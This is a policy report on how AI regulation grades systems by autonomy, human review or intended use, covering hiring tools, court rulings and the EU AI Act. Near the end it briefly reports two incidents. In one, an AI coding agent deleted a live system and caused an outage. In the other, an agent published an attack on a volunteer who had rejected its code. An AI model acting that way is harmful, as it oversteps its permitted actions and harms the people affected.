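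If she opens only the top 20 files instead, all five tests probably cover the other 380 rejections. The software is the same in both cases, so its vendor can't tell a customer whether most of these laws apply without knowing how the customer's recruiters work.

The tests differ less on the pre-screener. Under the first three, the applicants it rejects have had a solely automated decision, while those who reach the recruiter may not have. New York's audit covers everyone the tool assesses. In an example from the city's rule, an employer that uses software to screen CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit even though the software doesn't make the final hiring decision.

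The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on recruitment. It found that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. These employers often hadn't realised this, so they may not have provided the safeguards the law requires.

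New York's test is also flawed because the most heavily weighted criterion doesn't always decide the outcome. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30%, experience 35% and education 35%. One applicant gets 90 from the software and 70 on each of the other criteria, for a total of 76. Another gets 50 from the software and 72 on each of the others, for a total of 65.4. The second applicant is better on both of the more heavily weighted criteria but loses by more than ten points. If most applicants have similar experience and education, the software largely determines how they rank, yet the employer can truthfully say that its score isn't the most heavily weighted criterion.

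### When a credit score is the decision

A 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, made the EU's test broader than the word "solely" suggests. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

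The German court that heard OQ's case saw a gap in the law. A company that makes a solely automated decision has to give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain OQ's score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score were treated as merely a "preparatory act."

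How lenders used the score was important to the result. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the Court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear whether a score could be a decision at all, and the Court relied on the German court's account of lenders' practice.

The same reasoning could apply to hiring. An employer that buys rankings from an outside vendor and nearly always follows them looks much like the bank. The argument is weaker for an employer that built its own ranker, because that employer can explain its own rankings.

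The Court didn't give a number for "strongly", and the refusal rate alone is a poor measure. Suppose a bank refuses 98 out of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score without thinking, or they may be reading each file and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by having staff decide a random sample of these cases without seeing the score. The score would make little difference if they still refused 95 out of 100, but would account for at least 38 refusals if they refused only 60. SCHUFA can't easily run this test because it doesn't control how banks decide, but its own legal duties depend on how strongly they rely on the score.

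### Two reviewers at Uber

Dutch courts have considered the opposite situation, in which people had approved each decision. Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber deactivated a driver only after two employees on its risk team had agreed. Four drivers who had lost their accounts went to court in Amsterdam, and in 2021 the court accepted that these decisions weren't solely automated.

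The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found the reviews only symbolic. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers won their requests for information, while the fourth hadn't sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

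The appeal ruling is good evidence that courts can check whether a human really decided, even when two people signed off. But the drivers took more than two years to win, and they won only information about the decisions. They also knew that Uber had accused them of fraud, which gave them a reason to investigate. A job applicant rejected by email usually doesn't know whether anyone opened the application.

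A newer Dutch case concerns decisions that no person reviews. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber violates Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and choosing which driver gets it. Having two employees discuss every ride would be impractical, so the case is less likely to depend on whether human review was merely symbolic. It may depend instead on whether these decisions affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, and whether one of the exceptions covers them.

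### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Companies can already make solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but it is disputed whether such a decision can be "necessary" if a person could have made it instead. The proposal would make clear that a decision can be necessary even then.

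The proposal would make it easier for a lender to justify automatic loan decisions, and perhaps for an employer to justify automatic rejections. It would keep the word "solely", so the SCHUFA and Uber rulings would still help determine which decisions are covered. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it, and they can amend it first.

### Why silence from New York employers is hard to interpret

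About five months after New York City began enforcing its law, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers had posted bias audits, and 13 had posted notices for applicants.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and one that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, or it may have concluded that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that hasn't posted an audit is violating the law.

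The study's counts still limit what the compliance rate could be. The rate was about 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, about 9% if it covered half of them, and 100% if it covered only the 18 that posted an audit. Better searching wouldn't narrow this range much, because the missing fact is how each employer uses its software.

The published results are hard to interpret too. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In the city's example, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. American employers and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although New York's law doesn't require any particular result. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8.

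This could mean that the tools treat groups roughly equally, but employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. One violation a day at the maximum fine of $1,500 would cost $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Researchers quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research* suggest that lawyers may advise companies that ignoring the law is "less risky" than publishing evidence that someone could use against them.

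More audits have appeared since then. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find by early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. We can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many employers should have published an audit.

New York State's Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city's hotline failed to send 75% of the staff's test calls to the agency responsible for the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was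 told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The Comptroller's audit is strong evidence that the city's checks were poor, but much weaker evidence about employers that published no audits, because the 32 companies came from lists of those that had. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its system would have had trouble finding any. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

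### Whether these tests reward real review

Supporters of these tests argue that a law on automated decisions shouldn't cover every tool that contributes to one. Requiring a bias audit for a spreadsheet would waste money and make people take the law less seriously. That is a good reason to exclude trivial tools, but a law can do so by listing them, without examining how recruiters use them. New York and Colorado both exclude calculators, firewalls and spam filters by name.

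The better argument is that the tests give companies a reason to involve people properly. Under California's rules, an employer avoids the duties for automated decisions if its reviewers understand the software, consider other evidence and have the power to disagree. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, points out that enough human involvement takes a tool outside the definition and spares the business "burdensome compliance activities". As a result, some employers will presumably train their recruiters better and some applicants will get a fairer hearing.

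However, a nominal review is much faster than a real one. Reading 400 applications for three minutes each takes 20 hours, while clicking "approve" every five seconds takes 33 minutes. An employer using either method can claim the exemption until someone investigates, and the evidence of which method it used is in its own records. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes that organisations have implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the problem isn't limited to New York's weighting rule.

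A sincere reviewer may not be enough either. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people usually followed strongly biased recommendations. A recruiter could meet all of California's conditions and still miss the same bias, because the conditions concern her knowledge, analysis and authority and don't require evidence of how often she catches bias.

Colorado avoids part of this problem by making human review a duty instead of grounds for an exemption. If a ranking affects who gets an interview, the company still has its duties even when a recruiter signs off on the decision. When a rejected applicant asks for human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must "not default to the system output". This seems better because a company gains nothing by pretending that someone reviewed the original decision.

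It also burdens employers whose recruiters read every file carefully, since they must still give notices and explanations if they use a ranking. Companies have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which an employer with thousands of applicants may interpret in its own favor. They can also argue that the software's output was too minor a factor to count, although the attorney general may adopt rules with presumptions and examples that make this harder.

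Colorado will also depend heavily on its attorney general to find violations, since the law gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature set aside $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

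## Grading by application in the EU AI Act

Most of the laws in the previous section depend on how people use a system, so a vendor often can't tell whether they cover its product. The EU AI Act mostly avoids this problem because its rules depend on what the provider sells the system for.

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The laws cover toys, radio equipment and medical devices, among other things. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

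Neither route depends on how much the system does by itself. If medical device law requires an outside assessment of a diagnostic program, the program is high-risk whether it acts alone or only advises a doctor.

Annex III covers less than its headings suggest. For example, it covers software that sets workers' pay or working hours, but the European Commission says everyday decisions about office space or the timing of lunch breaks don't count.

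Autonomy does matter when the Commission updates the list. Under Article 7 of the amended Act (reproduced with changes marked in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider how autonomously such systems act and whether a person can override them, along with factors such as how many people they could harm and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. Autonomy can therefore help put a category of systems on the list, but an individual product's autonomy doesn't move it on or off.

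### The case for sorting by use

The argument for application-based grading is that the harm from an error depends on what the system is used for. A model's error in a birthday card is embarrassing, but the same model's error in a loan assessment can lead to someone losing their home. The European Commission gives a similar reason for including recruitment, saying that hiring decisions are the main way into the labour market and that employers have much more information and power than applicants. Both remain true when a recruiter has to approve the software's shortlist.

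The other part of the argument is practical. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when there is no evidence yet of how customers will use it. The instructions, advertising and technical documents already exist by then, so an inspector can read those instead of finding out whether a recruiter really opens the files.

However, a system's use indicates only part of its risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A system's purpose is a good guide to severity, but likelihood also depends on how accurate the system is and whether anyone catches its mistakes. Suppose two hiring tools each wrongly recommend rejecting 50 applicants out of 1,000. Recruiters at one employer catch 40 of those errors, while recruiters at the other catch 5. The Act puts both tools in the same category, even though the first employer wrongly rejects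 10 applicants and the second wrongly rejects 45.

This seems a reasonable choice for a rule that applies before a system is sold, since the provider can't know how good its customers' recruiters will be. The experiments on automation bias also give lawmakers good reason not to assume that reviewers will catch most errors. The drawback is that a provider gets no lighter classification when its customers review carefully.

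Sorting by use can also put tools that do nearly the same thing in different risk categories. In one of the Commission's examples, an employment agency's software ranks candidates and suggests vacancies to jobseekers, which makes it high-risk. A jobseeker's own tool for ranking vacancies isn't high-risk, because she controls it and it works outside the recruitment process. This distinction makes sense if the concern is an employer's power over applicants. But a popular vacancy ranker could steer many women away from better-paid jobs, and each would see only her own results.

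### Human oversight as a duty

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the list. The listed purposes are also interpreted so that a person's formal approval makes little difference. A system that evaluates job candidates is covered if it appreciably influences the decision, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. Software "makes decisions" about workers even when a manager formally decides but relies significantly on its output. By contrast, the manager's role could determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

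Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight that fits its risks, its context and its "level of autonomy". So a more autonomous system may need stronger oversight, although its autonomy didn't make it high-risk. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
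- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

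Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of the problem is a weak remedy. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure the combined accuracy of the system and its overseer, which is what matters to the patient or job applicant.

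### The exceptions applied to hiring

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low. However, the European Commission interprets all four conditions in light of a general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

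The Commission's hiring examples show where it draws the line:

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter | No | Narrow procedural task |
| Decides which qualifications the job needs | Yes | Affects who can succeed |
| Checks with the bar association that an applicant is a member | No | Only confirms a fact |
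| Schedules interviews | No | Purely logistical |
| Scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | Yes | Evaluates candidates |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | No | Detects patterns in finished decisions |
| Looks for inconsistent hiring by evaluating individual recruiters | Yes | Profiles the recruiters |

A narrow procedural task can include changing a document's format, flagging duplicates or sorting files into fixed categories. Hiding documents or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because doing so could affect the decision. The CV formatter from the earlier examples closely resembles a tool the Commission exempts, which puts CVs into a searchable database.

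The exception for improving finished work is narrow. It covers a system that flags a contradiction in a report or links the report's conclusions to the evidence, but not one that proposes a substantially different decision or changes the rights or economic position of the people affected. A "second opinion" tool would therefore often not qualify, even though it never acts and a person has already made a decision.

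Pattern detection gives the software a larger role. The software may compare a finished decision with earlier ones and flag a discrepancy, which could lead a person to change the decision. That person has to review the case properly, including the evidence behind the original assessment. The software can't suggest a new outcome.

Preparatory work includes finding the legal provisions or internal guidelines that an official will need, but not evaluating the case. The Commission also considers how close the task is to the final decision.

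Even a system that meets one of these conditions stays high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. In hiring, this rule probably matters more than the distinctions between the four conditions, because software that assesses applicants' suitability nearly always profiles them.

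### What a provider has to record

A provider that uses an exception must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The European Commission expects the document to describe the system's purpose, identify the listed use it falls under and the exception, and explain why the system doesn't profile anyone. Authorities can ask to see the document, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

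The amendments of July 2026 reduced the information that providers have to register but kept the duty to register. Registration should make these exemptions easier to check than those in New York, where an employer can decide that the hiring law doesn't apply without telling anyone. An inspector in the EU could start with a list of exempted hiring tools and ask for the reasoning behind each one. Customers can also check the database before buying.

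The database won't include every doubtful case. A provider that decides its product has no listed use doesn't have to register, because it isn't relying on an exception. If a vendor describes its CV ranker as a "talent insight dashboard" and never mentions hiring in its documents, authorities would have to find it without the database.

### How close this comes to an assistance test

The four exceptions partly restore the idea that software which only helps a person should face lighter rules. The two tools for writing job descriptions show this most clearly, because their classification depends on who makes the important choice. One is exempt because a recruiter chooses the qualifications, and the other is high-risk because the software chooses them.

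The exemption in Article 6(3) depends on whether a system affects the substance of a decision, whereas an exemption for decision support would normally depend on whether a person makes the final decision. Suppose a recruiter reads all 400 applications and often departs from the software's ranking. The ranker would qualify for an ordinary exemption for advice, because the recruiter is clearly the one deciding. It doesn't qualify under Article 6(3), because it evaluates the applicants and its ranking is meant to influence her.

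The EU's approach is closer to Colorado's, which excludes tools that organise information but covers rankings that affect the outcome. The two differ mainly in timing, since Colorado looks at how a company used the output in a particular decision, while the EU looks at what the provider intended before anyone used the system. The EU's classification of a ranking tool therefore doesn't change if a recruiter starts skipping files.

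If decision support means software that informs or recommends, the Act can exempt much of the software that informs but very little of the software that recommends. This fits fairly well with the evidence on how often people catch errors. A recruiter can usually check a reformatted CV against the original, but she can't easily tell whether a score of 71 should have been 78.

### Safety components after the 2026 amendments

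A different test applies to AI built into products, and it depends on the definition of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that definition in July because lawmakers thought it was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk.

A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Being part of a regulated product isn't enough. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

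The list that includes "user assistance" also includes "automation", so the EU has not adopted a lighter rule just for software that helps people. A feature that recommends a washing programme and one that chooses the programme by itself can both be excluded. Neither kind of feature can be excluded if its malfunction could start a fire.

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes an example from the guidelines, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Even if the provider describes its purpose purely as saving energy, the system is a safety component because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. Most smart-home features fall outside the category because their failure would only make a room uncomfortable or raise the energy bill. This account predates the July amendments, but Article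 6(1b) should lead to the same result for the gas appliance.

The amendments also exclude products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. AI in machinery will mostly be covered by machinery law instead of directly by the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law, and those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

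### A system that nobody has tested yet

None of the duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reported that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

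The guidelines, due on 2 February 2026, were also late, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this delay helped speed up the postponement. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the guidelines to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

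If a provider put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives a vendor a reason to launch a CV ranker in November 2027 and then avoid improving it.

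There is no enforcement record to show whether application-based grading works in the EU. Nobody knows how many providers will use the exceptions, how often they will use them wrongly, or whether authorities will notice. The claim that a purpose is easier to check than a reviewer's behaviour is plausible but untested.

### Agents without a single purpose

The main objection to sorting by use is that a general-purpose system has many uses. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) made this case in the American debate. Companies such as NVIDIA and IBM had suggested letting each industry's existing regulator oversee its AI. The Center thought that approach had made sense when nearly every AI system did one narrow job. It argued that general-purpose models can be misused in many fields at once, improve unusually fast and might escape human control. It proposed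 a central regulator, with stricter rules for more capable models.

The EU Act already does something similar by setting separate duties for general-purpose models alongside its list of uses. The heaviest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the compute threshold described earlier. The Center's objection therefore applies more to a law that relies only on use than to the EU Act as a whole.

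Agents are harder to grade by application because the same agent can do many jobs. An office agent might write up a meeting and then compare job applicants. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. On privacy, they write that when an agent keeps collecting personal data in different contexts, there is "no single 'original purpose'" against which to judge later uses. The underlying research paper, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

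Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses count as part of a general system's purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. An agent advertised for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk because it can screen CVs, even if no customer has asked it to.

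The Commission also treats connected tools, including agents that work together through linked actions, as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. In the earlier example, an employer used one tool to rank CVs, another to draft rejections and a third to send them at midnight. The third tool looks purely procedural, but it couldn't use the exception for procedural tasks as part of this arrangement. A separate tool can still be exempt if it doesn't feed into the decision.

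*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that "agent" isn't a legal category in the Act, but that agents meet every part of the definition of an AI system. According to a summary by Adam Leon Smith, one of its nine authors, the paper sorts agents into nine types of deployment and works out which laws apply to specific actions, such as sending an email, processing a refund or screening a CV. On this approach, a regulator doesn't have to identify a single purpose for the agent. The office agent can fall under the employment rules when it compares applicants, but not when it writes up a meeting.

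This is a good reply to the claim that agents cannot be sorted by use. But it gives up some of the practical advantage of sorting by use, which is knowing the use before sale. With a general agent, the important choice may come months later, when a customer types a request.

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a business customer that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this covers a business that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent to sift CVs. A provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the requirements, declare that it does and register it.

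Suppose a bakery with twelve employees asks a general agent to choose five people to interview from 80 applications. On this reading, the bakery becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. The bakery almost certainly doesn't know how the model was trained and may not know that the Act exists.

The company that made the agent normally has to give the bakery documents, information about known failures and technical access. But under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The draft guidelines give it a strong reason to do so, because a clear and consistent exclusion also keeps its own product out of the high-risk category. The bakery could then be responsible for most of the duties without having the information to fulfil them.

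This may be fair if the bakery ignored a prominent warning. A company shouldn't be held responsible for every use it has told customers to avoid. But a warning only protects job applicants if customers follow it, and an agent's maker could often protect them better by making the agent refuse to rank them.

Even a large company may be unable to comply. According to Smith, high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts while they run can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If that is still true in December 2027, the Act will in effect ban such agents from the listed uses, at least legally.

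### Problems with duties and problems with the list

Several of Gardhouse and Oueslati's criticisms concern what the Act requires of high-risk systems, not how it classifies them. Article 14 requires a way to stop a system in a safe state, but an agent that has already sent a payment may have no safe state. The Act also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, which is hard to define for an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. A law that classified systems by autonomy would have the same problems if it imposed the same duties.

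Better standards could solve some of these problems. Oversight has to fit a system's autonomy, so a standard could require human approval before irreversible payments instead of relying on a stop button afterwards. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly, including how people should oversee them.

They also criticise the Act's list of cyberattacks for leaving out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or document that an agent reads. This gap may be smaller than they suggest, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs, which seems broad enough to include hidden instructions. However, it doesn't protect users of agents that aren't high-risk.

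Better standards can't help with harm from uses that aren't on the list. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe two such incidents. In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. In February 2026, an agent using the software OpenClaw wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Writing code and publishing blog posts aren't listed uses in themselves, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't have covered either agent, even if the rules had been in force. The Commission couldn't easily add these uses to the list, because it can only add uses within the eight existing areas. Covering agents like these as a class would probably require new legislation.

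## The gradings compared on the same cases, and combined

A rule about autonomy would have covered the programming agent that deleted a live system at Amazon, though the EU's list of uses probably doesn't cover that agent. But the same rule would not cover a CV ranker, which the EU treats as high-risk. The table below applies a simple version of each grading to the six cases from the start of the report. The autonomy rule is strict when a system decides something without a person's approval. The decision-support exemption removes the duties for a system that only informs or recommends. The application rule is the EU AI Act's. The verdicts are this author's.

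| Case | Autonomy rule | Decision-support exemption | Application rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV formatter | Light | Exempt | Light, as a procedural task |
| CV ranker | Light | Exempt if the recruiter really decides | Strict |
| Pre-screener | Strict, because of the half it rejects | Not exempt | Strict |
| Automated recruiter | Strict | Not exempt | Strict |
| Photo agent | Strict | Not exempt | Light |
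| Laboratory chatbot | Light | Exempt | Light |

The autonomy rule and the exemption sort the cases the same way, except in who has to prove that the recruiter decides. The application rule sorts two systems differently from both, ranking the photo agent below the CV ranker, whereas the autonomy rule ranks it above.

This is the only reversal among the fifteen pairs, but many real products resemble one of those two systems. Spam filters and thermostats act alone and rarely hurt anyone. Credit scores and lists of military targets are only advice, but mistakes in them can ruin or end a life.

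The laboratory chatbot gets light treatment in every column, because none of the three rules measures uplift. (In the EU, the developer of the model underneath it may have separate duties.)

### Why the two systems change places

A simple model helps explain the reversal. It is this author's illustration, and the numbers are invented:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

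Severity here means the harm from one uncaught error. Suppose the photo agent makes 4,000 decisions about apparent duplicates, gets 1% of them wrong, and nobody checks. If losing a photo counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 40. The CV ranker scores 400 applicants and misplaces 5% of them, and the recruiter catches 30% of those errors. If losing a fair chance at a job counts as 100 units, the expected harm is 1,400, which is 35 times as much.

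Only very different numbers would change the order. The photo agent would be worse only if the recruiter caught more than 98% of the errors, or if losing a chance at a job were less than about three times as bad as losing a photo. So the application rule seems to rank this pair correctly.

The EU's list does worse with a programming agent that can change a company's live systems, because writing code isn't on it. If the agent makes 1,000 changes and one unchecked mistake causes an outage that does 10,000 units of harm, its expected harm is about seven times the ranker's.

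In the model, removing the human supervisor multiplies expected harm by 1 / (1 − catch rate). The multiplier is about 1.4 if the supervisor catches 30% of errors, 5 if they catch 80%, and 100 if they catch 99%.

Knowing whether a system is autonomous is therefore most useful to a regulator where human checkers catch nearly every error. If they miss most errors, a supervised system is almost as dangerous as an unsupervised one. Most of the catch rates measured in the experiments described earlier were far below 99%.

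The case for the decision-support exemption also depends on how often people catch errors. The more confident a lawmaker is that they do, the more reason there is to adopt both policies.

Severity can vary much more than this. A death might be a million times worse than a lost photo, while a catch rate of 30% changes expected harm by a factor of only 1.4. Because the factors multiply, the one that varies most across the systems a law covers will usually determine which are most dangerous. A law about all software should probably sort by use first. In a law about a single field, severity varies less, so a regulator can learn more from autonomy. Any car can kill someone, which may be partly why autonomy levels seemed a natural way to sort cars.

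Replacing a person with a better automated check, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, makes a system more autonomous but lowers its expected harm.

### What the model leaves out

Autonomy usually increases the number of decisions. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each decision gets through 160 in an eight-hour day. Without her, the system might make 16,000. If she was catching 30% of the errors, removing her multiplies total harm by about 143, compared with 1.4 if the number of decisions stayed the same. This is a point in favour of autonomy-based grading. But the useful work also rises a hundredfold, so harm per decision goes up by only 43%, and advisory tools can also work at great volume.

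Copies of the same system can make correlated errors. Suppose ten employers each wrongly drop 5% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly drop a given qualified applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten follow the advice of the same ranker for similar vacancies, and it makes the same mistake about the applicant every time, the chance is one in twenty. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but losing every job is much worse than losing one. An autonomy rule would not account for this, because the ranker only advises.

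The model leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce, as they did in the trials with radiologists. It also leaves out uplift, since good advice to a would-be attacker contains no error for anyone to catch. A better estimate of that danger would multiply the number of people who attempt an attack by the uplift and by the severity of a successful attack.

### Who knows the facts, and what evasion costs

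As earlier examples showed, only the customer knows how a system is set up and whether a person really decides, while the provider of a narrow product knows its application before the first sale. This difference also makes an autonomy threshold easier to avoid than a rule based on application. A company can get below the threshold by adding an approval button, much as some carmakers have kept a nominal driver. The button costs little, and customers may like it. Hiding what a narrow product does is more expensive, because a vendor that stops telling recruiters that its software ranks CVs will probably sell less of it.

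General agents weaken that advantage. The seller of an office agent can exclude hiring in its terms and lose few customers, since most want the agent for something else.

The gradings also burden different harmless tools. An autonomy rule burdens ordinary automation, such as software that makes backups or sorts email, and an exemption for advice doesn't cover these programs because they act. An application rule doesn't affect them, but it burdens harmless tools in serious fields. For example, the maker of the CV formatter has to document and register its reasons for placing the tool outside the strict category.

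Grading by autonomy suits general-purpose agents better than grading by application. Nobody can list all the jobs a customer will give an office agent, but its permissions are visible. A statute could impose duties when someone lets an agent delete records or send payments. Under an application rule, the regulator either waits for the customer's request or treats every general agent as high-risk in advance. The exemption fits worst, because the same agent may give advice in one message and act on it in the next.

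### A matrix for medical software

Since each grading leaves out something important, several regulators have combined them. The best-known scheme is in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). IMDRF, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its matrix has nine cells and four categories, of which IV has the greatest impact on patients:

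| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use its information for immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by picking out early signs of a disease. It only "informs" if no action will follow from it in the near term. The manufacturer's statement of intended use determines the cell, and software for several conditions goes in the highest category that applies. IMDRF doesn't present the matrix as a legal classification, and countries can use their own classifications.

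The columns measure something other than autonomy, although they resemble an autonomy scale. Software that analyses brain scans to help doctors choose a stroke treatment is in category IV, even though a doctor makes the choice. An app that detects when a sleeper stops breathing and plays a tone to wake them, without anyone approving the tone, is in category III. A rule based on autonomy would rank the app above the brain-scan software.

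If the rows are numbered from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical) and the columns from 1 (informs) to 3 (treats or diagnoses), the category is the sum of the two numbers minus 2, with a minimum of I. One step down in the software's role therefore offsets one step up in seriousness.

Whether that trade is right depends on how much protection each step gives. Suppose an uncaught error in a critical condition does ten times as much harm as one in a serious condition. Moving from diagnosing to guiding would then have to remove 90% of the harm to justify the same category. If the only protection is a doctor who catches 30% of the errors, the matrix is too lenient towards advice about critical conditions. The matrix may still be about right if guidance also leaves time for further tests.

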